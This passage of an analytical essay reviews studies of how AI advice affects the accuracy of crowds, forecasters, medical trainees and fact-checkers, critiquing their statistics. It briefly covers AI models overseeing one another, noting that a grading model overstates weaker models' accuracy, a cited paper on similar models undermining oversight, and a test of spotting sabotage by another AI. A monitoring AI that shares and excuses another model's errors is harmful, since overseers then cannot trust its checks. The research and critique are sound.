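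The losses in the model can be small. In the example with 100 people, the original estimates are worth 100 independent judgments. The final belief is worth about 95 without an AI, and about 91 with the fast AI that under-represents the minority. Giving a group too little weight reduces accuracy only slightly when everyone's errors are independent and equally large. The loss would be greater if the minority knew things that the majority did not, or if the AI learned from only a few people. Suppose 100 people listen equally to one another and give half their weight to the slow AI, but it learns from only ten of them. Their final belief would be worth about 12 independent judgments.

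Acemoglu and colleagues' advice to update slowly also depends on the assumption that no new evidence arrives. Burglary figures change every year, and an AI that kept its old answers would give millions of people an outdated number.

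## Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

It is usually hard to check whether people's judgments have moved towards an AI's, because nobody recorded what they thought before they had one to ask. But forecasting websites have kept dated predictions for years, and events later show which were right.

In the preprint *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used records from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Metaculus combines their estimates into a community forecast, a median that gives recent estimates more weight. Spiro asked whether different AI models make the same forecasting mistakes, and whether Metaculus forecasters' estimates moved closer to the models' estimates after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

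### Three models and 568 questions

Spiro collected 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes became known between 2019 and 2025. He gave each question's title and background to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked for a probability. Their developers have since replaced all three models.

He scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

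| Forecaster | Brier score, all 568 questions | Brier score, 414 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| Metaculus community | 0.084 | 0.100 |

The last column leaves out 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% sure, since they may have learned the outcome in training. This rule is rough because it also removes easy questions. On the rest, GPT-4o and Gemini did barely better than someone who always says 50%. With or without the 154 questions, the community's score was about half that of the best model.

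Spiro then subtracted the outcome from each forecast to get its error, and calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated. The correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. He contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which he cites from a 2014 paper, and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

### What a correlation of 0.77 means

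That conclusion is too strong, because forecasters' errors on the same event all include its outcome. If two forecasters forecast 50% for every event, both have an error of −0.5 when an event happens and +0.5 when it does not. Their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither has made any judgment.

The same thing happens to forecasters who know something. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters use entirely separate sources, each of which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each forecaster says 70% or 30% accordingly. When the event happens, a forecaster's average forecast is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so the average error is −0.42. When it does not happen, the average error is +0.42. The two forecasters' errors therefore have a covariance of 0.42², or about 0.176, and each has a variance of 0.21. The correlation is 0.176/0.21 = 0.84, higher than Spiro's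 figure, even though a mistake by one forecaster does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

More generally, if half of all events happen and forecasters with separate evidence are well calibrated (events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time), the correlation between their errors is four times their Brier score. For Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18, that is about 0.64 to 0.73. The three models were not well calibrated, so we can't tell from this how much of the 0.77 comes from shared mistakes, but a correlation nearly that high could arise without any.

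The same problem affects Spiro's estimate that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones (the usual formula for the effective number of judgments gives 1.18). By that formula, 101 forecasters like the two in the example would be equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones, yet their majority would almost always be right. The formula describes their average forecast, which would almost always be on the right side of 50% but would stay near 58% or 42% however many people contributed.

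A fairer test would be to calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not, which would make it zero in the example. Another would be to use Spiro's method to calculate the correlation between individual Metaculus forecasters. He reports neither, but the correlation between the human forecasters would probably be well above 0.3, because people with separate evidence and a Brier score of 0.15 would have a correlation of about 0.6.

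In Spiro, the models' average errors are better evidence of a shared fault. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of 11 points.

### Looking for the models' influence

To find out whether the models had influenced people, Spiro compared community forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. For each question, he used the last forecast before 1 November 2022 and the first one after 1 February 2023. The community tended to move toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20.

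This could have happened without any influence from the models, because forecasters also learn from the news, and if the models' forecasts were accurate, the news would tend to move people towards them. Spiro therefore used a regression to separate movement towards the models from movement towards the actual outcome. The coefficient for the models was 0.023, meaning that when they were ten points above the community, the community's forecast rose by an extra 0.23 points. The coefficient was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

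The study was too small to rule out an influence. If the true coefficient were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough. But by the method that gives his 23%, 500 questions would detect it only about 46% of the time, and the customary 80% would require about 1,300. His confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the community may have moved as much as 7% of the way to the models.

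The timing is a more serious weakness. The second forecast dates from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, before any of Spiro's three models existed, so he was using them as a stand-in for an early ChatGPT that few forecasters may have consulted. We can infer very little from the result about forecasters who have had several years to get used to much better systems.

Metaculus forecasters are also unusual. Many are experienced, and together they were far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. The community forecast is a median, so a small group copying a model can shift it only slightly. Spiro also found no change in the variance of community forecasts, but he measured how much they varied from question to question, which doesn't show whether individual forecasts on the same question had become more alike.

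### Five categories of bias

In his last study, Spiro tested whether the community's biases came to resemble the models'. He sorted questions into five subjects and calculated the average error in each. The correlation between the community's average errors and the models' across the five subjects was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro infers that the models had learned biases people already had, and suggests that forecasters may since have corrected for them.

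Each correlation is based on only five data points, some of which represent very few questions. The later period has eight questions on technology and six on health, so one different outcome in technology would change that subject's average by more than 12 points. A test of whether the correlation had changed gave p = 0.92. When recalculated from Spiro's figures without technology, the correlations are 0.55 before ChatGPT and 0.41 after, so the apparent reversal depends entirely on that subject.

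The outcome problem applies here too. If fewer new technologies arrived than anyone expected, the models and the community would both appear to overestimate technology, even if they had reasoned differently. It is plausible that models inherit human misconceptions, but these 250 or so questions are weak evidence for it.

### How newer models compare

Spiro tested old models, so the results don't show how today's AIs compare with human forecasters. Douven tested 15 newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. On 208 questions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.273, which is worse than always saying 50%. The market scored 0.132, even when judged by its prices at the time that model's training data ended.

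Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions settled before its training data ended and on only 44% of those settled later. Douven found that the average forecast of small models had a 36% worse Brier score than that of large commercial models on all 208 questions, but only a 9% worse score on 94 questions settled after every model's training. Much of the models' apparent forecasting skill may therefore be memory of outcomes in their training data.

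Models did much better at football. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models forecast 44 results at the 2026 World Cup before the matches were played. Groups of models that discussed their forecasts were about as accurate as Polymarket, where people bet real money, although the models had no news from the year before the tournament. The favourite won 35 of the 44 times, so general knowledge of which teams are strong could predict most results. The sample is also too small to detect a modest difference in accuracy between the models and Polymarket.

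Comparisons between models and people also depend on which people are chosen. Douven points to an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 models matched that of 925 human forecasters on 31 questions. Those people were volunteers who each made their forecasts once, whereas traders in a market keep reacting to news and to one another.

Neither Douven nor Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues let the models search the web, so their results may understate the accuracy of an AI that can read current news. If such an AI forecasts better than the typical individual but worse than the community, copying it would make each forecaster more accurate but the community less accurate, as in Cato and Inoue's paradox.

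### Several AIs instead of one

People could also use different AIs, which helps a crowd only if the AIs are wrong about different questions.

In the earlier crowd, people are right 60% of the time on their own, and 30% of them copy an AI that is right 90% of the time. Whenever the AI is wrong, so is the majority. If the copiers are split equally among three AIs of the same accuracy, the majority is wrong only when all three AIs are. If 60% of people copy an AI, again split equally among the three, the majority is wrong when at least two of the AIs are. The table shows the majority's accuracy.

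| AIs that people copy | 30% of people copy | 60% of people copy |
|---|---|---|
| One, or three that always make the same mistakes | 90% | 90% |
| Three that share half their mistakes | 95% | 94% |
| Three with independent errors | 99.9% | 97% |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes are, using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

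Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers tempt almost everybody, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether people fall for the same ones. Their measure also doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. For those, the relevant test is whether two models are wrong on the same questions more often than expected by chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that works for both kinds of question. It subtracts the agreement that two models would reach by chance, given their accuracy, and divides the result by the most they could have exceeded chance:

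(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Unlike Spiro's correlation, the score is zero when the models' mistakes are independent.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models and compared each one with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The overlap was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. If the trend has continued since 2025, people who choose the best AI from each company get less variety than they might expect from the number of companies.

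Shared mistakes also make one AI less useful for checking another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the same company.

### Votes among models

A person could also ask many AIs and take the most common answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tried this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), giving 305 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The most common answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini alone.

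They attribute this to shared misconceptions. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. The paper does not explain how they calculated this figure. If it includes questions that only one model missed, it overstates the agreement, since a single model always agrees with itself. Some of the hardest questions referred to documents the models had not seen or to recent court rulings, so some shared errors reflect missing information.

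The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was well above their average accuracy of 74.6%, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. Someone who didn't know which AI was best at Colombian law would have done better to poll them all than to pick one at random. Shared errors still made the vote much less accurate than it could have been. If 15 models with that average accuracy had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time, which is about 14 percentage points higher than the actual vote.

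The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and presents this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time, and in either case nobody could tell which answer to trust without already knowing the law.

### Discussion among models

Developers can also have models discuss a question before answering, which might expose mistakes that a vote would not. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three, gave each model its own first answer and reasons, and had them exchange short messages until they agreed.

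In one task the models used 14 photographs to estimate how many plastic disks were in a jar. After talking, groups with one model from each company gave more accurate answers than the average of their members' first estimates, while groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing. The same happened when the models judged whether a conference had accepted or rejected research papers, though the researchers tested the groups of copies on only 20 papers.

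Fortuna and Bertalanič found much the same with open models and estimation questions. When copies of one model debated, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed. An observer might mistake this convergence for growing certainty, much as the Zurich students became more confident without becoming more accurate as a group. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not draw conclusions about debates between different models because of a fault in the software that passed answers between them.

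Mixing models also has limits. In three of the four tasks that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tried, a single model was more accurate than the mixed groups. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the answers of 4,928 combinations of models, and none significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with separate teams of each model, so variety helped most when no single model was clearly better.

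However, the best model is hard to identify in advance. Google's was the most accurate on the jars and the World Cup but the least accurate of the three at spotting sabotage by another AI, and Anthropic's was the best judge of the papers. When people choose different AIs, they are therefore less likely to all rely on the wrong one for a given question, even if the AIs share many of their mistakes.

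## Medical novices diagnosing scans with the same AI

In two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, He, Li and colleagues (2025) gave some medical trainees an AI for diagnosing lung cancer and withheld it from others. They report in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* that trainees who used the AI while reading scans made fewer mistakes, and that those mistakes were less alike than the mistakes of trainees without it. Forecasting records can't show what happens when everyone in a group consults the same AI, because nobody knows which forecasters did so.

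### Training with the AI and working with it

All 576 trainees were novices at reading scans. They heard a one-hour lecture on lung disease and then attended a 25-minute workshop covering ten real cases. Each then worked alone to classify 30 chest CT scans as benign or malignant. Half the scans showed cancers confirmed by examining the tissue after surgery. The other half showed nodules that had not changed significantly in three years. The top 3% of trainees won a prize of about $29.

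The AI was a specialised predictor that the company LinkDoc had trained on more than 40,000 cases. It outlined the suspicious nodule on the scan, estimated the probability that it was cancer, and listed seven features, such as the nodule's volume and location. If a probability of 50% or more counts as a diagnosis of cancer, the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83.3%). He and colleagues warned the trainees that the AI was not always correct and that they were responsible for the final diagnosis.

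Study 1 had 336 trainees, randomly assigned to four groups of 84. One group never saw the AI. The other three saw it only in the workshop, only while classifying the 30 scans, or both times.

### Committees that never met

Doctors at the hospital often ask a colleague for a second opinion and, if the two disagree, a third colleague to break the tie, which always gives the same result as a majority vote among the three. He and colleagues later applied this rule to answers the trainees had given separately. They formed every possible trio within each group (95,284 in all), took the majority's answer on each scan and counted how often it was right.

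They then worked out how accurate each trio would have been if its members' errors were independent. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the three trainees' accuracy over all the scans, including any help from the AI, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be their error rates. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has the probability

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂q₃ + p₁q₂p₃ + q₁p₂p₃.

Three people who are each right 67.8% of the time, like the average trainee without AI, would together reach 75.6% accuracy if their errors were independent. The actual committees of three reached 70.5%, so their dependence penalty, the difference between the two figures, was 5.1 percentage points.

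| When trainees saw the AI | Average trainee | Committee of three | Committee with independent errors | Dependence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| Task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Voting raised accuracy by only 2.7 points out of a possible 7.8 without the AI, but by 7.5 points out of a possible 9.5 with the AI in both phases.

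If all the trainees had copied the AI, each would have been right 83.3% of the time, better than the average trainee in any of the groups. But their committees would also have been right 83.3% of the time, a penalty of more than nine points. The trainees who had the AI in both phases were individually a little less accurate than the AI, but their committees beat it by more than five points.

Study 2 tested which effects of the AI remained after it was removed. It had 240 new trainees in three groups of 80. One group used the AI on the first 15 scans. Another had seen a reduced version in training, which showed the nodule and the probability but not the other features. Everyone diagnosed the last 15 scans without AI, and the results below cover only those scans.

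| Earlier contact with the AI | Average trainee | Committee of three | Dependence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 82.1% | 5.2 points |
| Full version on the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 2.6 points |
| Reduced version in training | 82.4% | 86.1% | 5.8 points |

The trainees who had used the AI on the first 15 scans had no AI verdict to copy on the last 15, so their higher accuracy and smaller penalty must have come from what they had learned. The copying model does not include such learning.

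### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

The trainees used the AI's advice selectively. Those who had the AI only during the task departed from its advice 22.8% of the time when it was right and 66.7% when it was wrong. For the group that had the AI in both phases, the rates were 15.5% and 65.5%. On the first 15 scans of Study 2, they were 13.8% and 75.6%.

Each scan has only two possible diagnoses, so any trainee who disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis was right. When the AI was wrong, about two thirds of the trainees were therefore still right on average, well over the half needed for a majority. Too few of them adopted the AI's mistakes to cross the copying model's threshold.

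The AI's mistakes therefore account for little of the penalty. If every trainee in the task-only group had had a 77.2% chance of being right on each scan the AI got right, and a 66.7% chance on each scan it got wrong, the group's penalty would have been only 0.2 points, compared with the actual 2.3. For the group that had the AI in both phases, the same calculation gives 0.8 points, compared with the actual 2.0. The rest of the penalty arose because some scans were harder than others, whether or not the AI was right about them.

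Trainees in the task-only group accepted 77.2% of the AI's right answers and 33.3% of its wrong ones, so one trainee's agreement multiplies the odds that the AI is right by about 2.3. The AI's accuracy on these scans gives starting odds of 5 to 1, which the trainee's agreement raises to nearly 12 to 1.

He and colleagues do not report how the trainees without AI did on the five scans that the AI got wrong, so it is hard to say how many people the AI misled. If 90% of those trainees were right on those scans, the AI misled about a quarter of its users, but if only two thirds were right, it did no harm on balance.

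He and colleagues also argue that training with the AI made people better at judging its advice. Trainees who had seen it in the workshop accepted its right answers more often, but they were no better at rejecting its wrong ones. As further evidence, the paper counts the AI as diagnosing cancer only when its probability was at least 95%. By that standard it was wrong on 13 scans, and the trainees who had also trained with it departed from it more often on those, 81% of the time compared with 71%. But at least eight of the 13 were cancers to which the AI had given a probability of 50% or more, so trainees who diagnosed cancer on those scans were counted as departing from the AI even though the probability they saw favored cancer.

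Other studies find people less discerning. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who initially disagreed with the AI tended to keep their own judgment whether the AI was right or wrong. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), an AI raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points even though they gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Such stubbornness makes individuals less accurate, but it can protect a group, because people who move only slightly towards an AI's answer take on little of its error.

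### Mistakes the trainees already shared

The trainees without AI had a penalty of more than five points in both studies. They had all heard the same lecture and read the same scans, and some scans misled most of them. People often make the same mistakes without AI. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) used the Q-statistic to measure how similar respondents' errors were. It is 0 for independent errors and approaches 1 when two respondents get the same questions wrong. Pairs of people averaged 0.39, and pairs of language models averaged 0.86.

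The novices shared a tendency to raise false alarms. Committees without AI diagnosed cancer on 41.5% of the benign scans, compared with 13.2% for committees whose members had the AI only during the task. The AI helped because it did not share the trainees' main mistake. In the earlier calculations, an adviser also helped a crowd most under this condition. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a Max Planck Society account of a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, describes the reverse, in which people often knew the right diagnosis when AIs failed.

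The committees that had the AI only during the task missed 21.6% of cancers, compared with 17.5% for those without it. Only the group that had the AI in both phases reduced both kinds of error, missing 9.1% of cancers and raising false alarms on 13.2% of benign scans. The dependence penalty counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, although patients would not consider them equally serious.

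A committee can allow for correlated errors by changing its voting rule, for example by ordering more tests if even one of its three members suspects cancer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) studied such rules using 174,384 votes from 28 language models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Setting the required number of votes according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, instead of always using a majority, reduced losses by about 16%.

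### Does a smaller penalty mean more independent thinking?

He and colleagues suggest that using the AI during the task helped each trainee refine their own way of reading scans, so that their remaining errors differed. The penalty can't establish this. Because the trainees worked alone, the penalty depends almost entirely on how unevenly their mistakes were spread across the scans. It would shrink if the AI helped most on the scans nearly everyone misread, even if the trainees all kept reasoning alike. The fall in false alarms fits this simpler explanation well.

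For each mistake a trainee made, they also counted how many others in the group made it too, then averaged the counts. This average falls whenever people make fewer mistakes, even if the mistakes are no less alike. It is therefore fairer to compare it with the number expected if errors were independent, which is the group's error rate multiplied by the 83 other members.

| When trainees saw the AI | Others who made the same mistake | Expected with independent errors |
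|---|---|---|
| Never | 47 | 27 |
| Training only | 41 | 24 |
| Task only | 26 | 20 |
| Both | 21 | 16 |

Even after this correction, the errors of trainees who used the AI during the task were much closer to independent. Training alone had a smaller, mixed effect. The excess of common errors fell slightly, from about 20 to 17, but the dependence penalty rose from 5.1 to 6.4 points.

They can disagree because the penalty also depends on how accurate people are. Committees of people who guess at random have no accuracy to lose. Up to a point, committees with more accurate members could gain more from independent errors. He and colleagues conclude that AI in training makes people reason more alike. Their count of common errors doesn't support this, and in Study 2 the corrected count was about the same for the group that trained with the reduced AI as for the group that trained without AI.

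### From three people to three million

We can infer little about a national electorate from the accuracy of a committee of three, because very different patterns of error can produce the same committee accuracy. The table shows two invented patterns that both come close to the actual results for the trainees without AI.

| Accuracy on the 30 scans | Average trainee | Committee of three | Very large crowd |
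|---|---|---|---|
| 87% on twenty scans, 29% on ten | 67.7% | 70.4% | 67% |
| 54% on twenty scans, 95% on ten | 67.7% | 70.4% | practically 100% |

The dependence penalty for a committee of three is five points in both cases, but the first case has ten scans that mislead most people and the second has none.

The shared errors show that the real trainees were closer to the first pattern. If at least half of the 84 had been right on every scan, no trainee's mistake could have been shared by more than 41 others. In the group without AI, a mistake was shared by 47 others on average, so on some scans most of the group must have been wrong.

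The counts are too low to settle the matter for the groups that had the AI during the task, but the rates at which they rejected wrong advice give some idea. If 66.7% of people are right on average across the AI's five mistakes, a majority can be wrong on at most three of them. A very large crowd of such trainees would therefore outvote the AI on at least two of the five mistakes, and possibly on all five.

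*Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) compares individual pathologists with majority votes in groups of up to nine. When the AI's advice was wrong, pathologists kept their own correct judgment 73.5% of the time individually, 96.4% in groups of three and 96.7% in groups of nine. When the AI's advice was correct but contradicted them, they accepted it 77.9% of the time individually, 85.2% in groups of three and 87.8% in groups of nine. Groups of nine did little better than groups of three, which suggests that many pathologists shared most of the remaining errors.

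### Would a chatbot have the same effect?

The trainees saw the AI's verdict beside the scan, so they could compare the two, and they had been told to expect mistakes. He and colleagues think this is why the trainees learned from the AI even though it gave them complete answers. They say further studies would have to test whether the result holds for generative AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about burglaries usually sees only its reply, not the police records.

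People with nothing to check an answer against did much worse in five experiments with 3,132 participants. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose these questions because their chatbot nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people who could consult the chatbot answered 10% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for people without it, but were more than twice as confident.

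Money only partly reduced the damage. In another experiment, people with the chatbot were right 11% of the time when nothing was at stake and 16% of the time when they gained or lost ten cents per answer. With the same stakes, people without it were right 27% of the time. The trainees could also win a prize, so incentives alone probably don't explain why they resisted wrong advice. They more likely resisted it because they could see the evidence, though the experiments differ in other ways, including how often the AI was right.

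The chatbot also nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, which fell from 44% to 3% in one experiment. People who would otherwise abstain and leave a crowd's decision to those who know more can then add votes to the AI's wrong answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues measured only individuals, but Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) also looked at the crowd in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023, they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult a chatbot that the researchers had told to follow the methods of the best forecasters. A second group's chatbot was told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

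Both forecasting chatbots reduced the average person's error, by 24% and 28%, and neither made the crowd's score worse. One question distorted the results because many people seem to have confused Bitcoin's computing power with its price, so the table excludes that question. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

| Chatbot | Average individual error | Crowd's error, based on medians |
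|---|---|---|
| Weak, no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful forecaster | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased forecaster | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The biased chatbot made the average person more accurate but the crowd less accurate. This is likely because wild guesses barely affect a median, so a chatbot that mainly prevents them helps individuals but not the crowd. The chatbot's own errors probably also shift the median. When asked directly, the biased chatbot gave forecasts that were too high on all six questions, by 13% to 471%.

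This is only suggestive, because Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the Bitcoin question after seeing the data, and they remain undecided about the effect on crowds. Their description of the crowd's score could also mean either the error of the median forecast or the median of the individual errors, and only the first measures the crowd's accuracy.

Teams that work together may also differ from crowds whose answers someone else combines. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, teams tried to reproduce published social science results. Teams with AI assistance succeeded at a similar rate to those without it (91% versus 94%), but the human-only teams found significantly more major coding errors. An AI can also help a team without supplying an answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a chatbot facilitated discussions in which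 groups had to choose the best candidate. It brought out more information about the right candidate when it facilitated for the whole group than when it assisted each member separately.

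## Fact-checkers shown evidence without a verdict

The medical trainees probably resisted wrong diagnoses because they could see the scan themselves. An AI that showed its users the evidence without a verdict would put them in a similar position. A Google DeepMind team came closest to testing this in 2025, although it was studying a different problem. People increasingly struggle to check what AI models write, and the team wanted to know whether help from another AI would make human fact-checkers more accurate.

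The raters, recruited online, judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. Google's chatbot wrote the sentences in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and three trained fact-checkers per sentence supplied the reference answers. Raters could search the web. Without AI help, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time.

The AI was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted replies. They took the most common label as the AI's answer and the share of replies with that label as its confidence. Its answers were right 87.7% of the time.

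The AI was right only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority. When the team used the majority's answer on those sentences and the AI's on the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%. The team chose the 62% cut-off using the same data, so that figure may be slightly too high.

### Nine kinds of help

The team then tested which kinds of help made people more accurate on those 280 sentences, using ten separate groups that averaged 72 people each. One group worked without the AI, and each of the others saw a different selection from its output. Everyone who saw the quotations also saw the search results they came from. In the "debate" version, raters saw one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

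The team gave percentages for some versions but only regression results for others, so the approximate figures in this table are converted from the regression results.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's label right | AI's label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 71% | about 64% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
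| Label alone, or quotations and reasoning without a label | 69–71% | at least 78% | 53–57% |
| Label and confidence | about 68% | about 78% | about 53% |
| Quotations, reasoning and labels | 69.8% | 86% | about 44% |
| Quotations, reasoning, labels and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 58% |

Only the quotations with search results made raters significantly more accurate overall. They helped when the AI's label was right and did not make raters less accurate when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and labels were the most accurate when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, more than half of their answers were wrong, and people without any help did much better.

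These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier comparison of verdicts with evidence. If they held for every sentence the AI got wrong, a very large crowd would start repeating the AI's mistakes once about two thirds of people had seen its reasoning and labels. Quotations alone would not have this effect, however many people saw them, because they left people slightly more accurate than before.

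That comparison assumed people would be right only 35% of the time when the evidence misled them, but raters who saw quotations were right 64% of the time when the AI's label was wrong. However, the AI may have mislabeled some sentences by misreading sound quotations. The team sorted sentences by the AI's final label, not by the quality of its evidence, and acknowledges this as a limitation. The 64% may therefore overstate how well people do when the evidence is bad.

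### Why labels misled the raters

Raters shown only the AI's label did not do significantly worse on its mistakes, but they did clearly worse when the label came with reasoning or a confidence score. This suggests that they were not simply obeying the AI. An argument for the label can make further checking seem unnecessary, which a bare label is less likely to do.

Raters who saw the AI's confidence score next to its label still did worse on the AI's mistakes than people working alone, even though the AI's confidence on these sentences was never above 62%. The display gave the score as a number and described it as low, medium or high. The team had also warned raters in several places that the AI's output could be misleading.

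In a further experiment, doubling the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their answers right did not solve the problem either. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw reasoning and labels still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same incentive.

The DeepMind researchers think quotations worked better because people had to analyse them to reach an answer. People also spent more time on each sentence with quotations than without help. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw only search results spent the longest and were hardly more accurate than those with no help. The evidence seems to have been useful because the AI selected the relevant passages.

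### Practised raters

The benefit of quotations did not last. By the next round, people in the same pool had become better fact-checkers, partly through practice on this and similar tasks. Their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all 1,918 sentences. On the 280 difficult ones it was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group in the earlier test.

Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The AI's full output, with reasoning, labels and confidence, now made raters significantly less accurate (70.0% instead of 74.1%). Experienced people had less to gain from the AI's research, but the AI could still lead them to give up correct answers.

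This makes the result hard to apply to the public. Most people who ask a chatbot about burglary figures are beginners at checking such claims, so they may be more like the earlier raters. But they are also less likely to read the quotations carefully than someone paid to do so.

### Did the raters' errors become independent?

The DeepMind team wanted accurate ratings and did not examine whether evidence made people's errors more or less alike, but its figures on majority votes give some indication.

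The ten groups had too few ratings per sentence for majority votes, so the team showed the quotations and search results to another 264 people. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority was right 84.5% of the time. (It is a coincidence that the individual figure matches that of the unaided raters on all 1,918 sentences.)

If the raters' errors had been independent, the majority would have scored higher, by an amount that depends on the number of raters per sentence. The new experiment averaged 6.4 raters per sentence, and the first unaided set averaged 5.5. To make the comparison fair, the team discarded ratings until the two sets matched. It does not report the matched average, which must be 5.5 or less.

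| Raters per sentence, each right 75.1% of the time | Majority's accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|
| 3 | 84.5% |
| 5 | 89.8% |
| 7 | 93.1% |

The dependence penalty was about five percentage points if each sentence had about five raters, but zero if the matching left only three. The team also counted tied votes as "inaccurate", which could have raised or lowered the majority's score depending on how many sentences really were inaccurate.

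It is also unclear whether evidence made voting more useful. Voting raised accuracy by 5.5 points, from 75.1% to 80.6%, among unaided raters on the full set of sentences, and by 9.4 points among raters who saw quotations on the difficult sentences. But an appendix gives the unaided majority's accuracy as 84.7%, which would make the two gains almost identical. The two groups also judged different sets of sentences, and many of the raters who saw quotations had already practised.

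The final round allows a better comparison, because practised raters judged the same sentences in the same period with and without help. The team reports the accuracy of the combined system, in which raters decide the 280 difficult sentences and the AI decides the other 1,638. The AI's part stays the same, so any change in the combined score comes from the raters. A 0.1-point change in that score means a change of about 0.7 points in the raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences.

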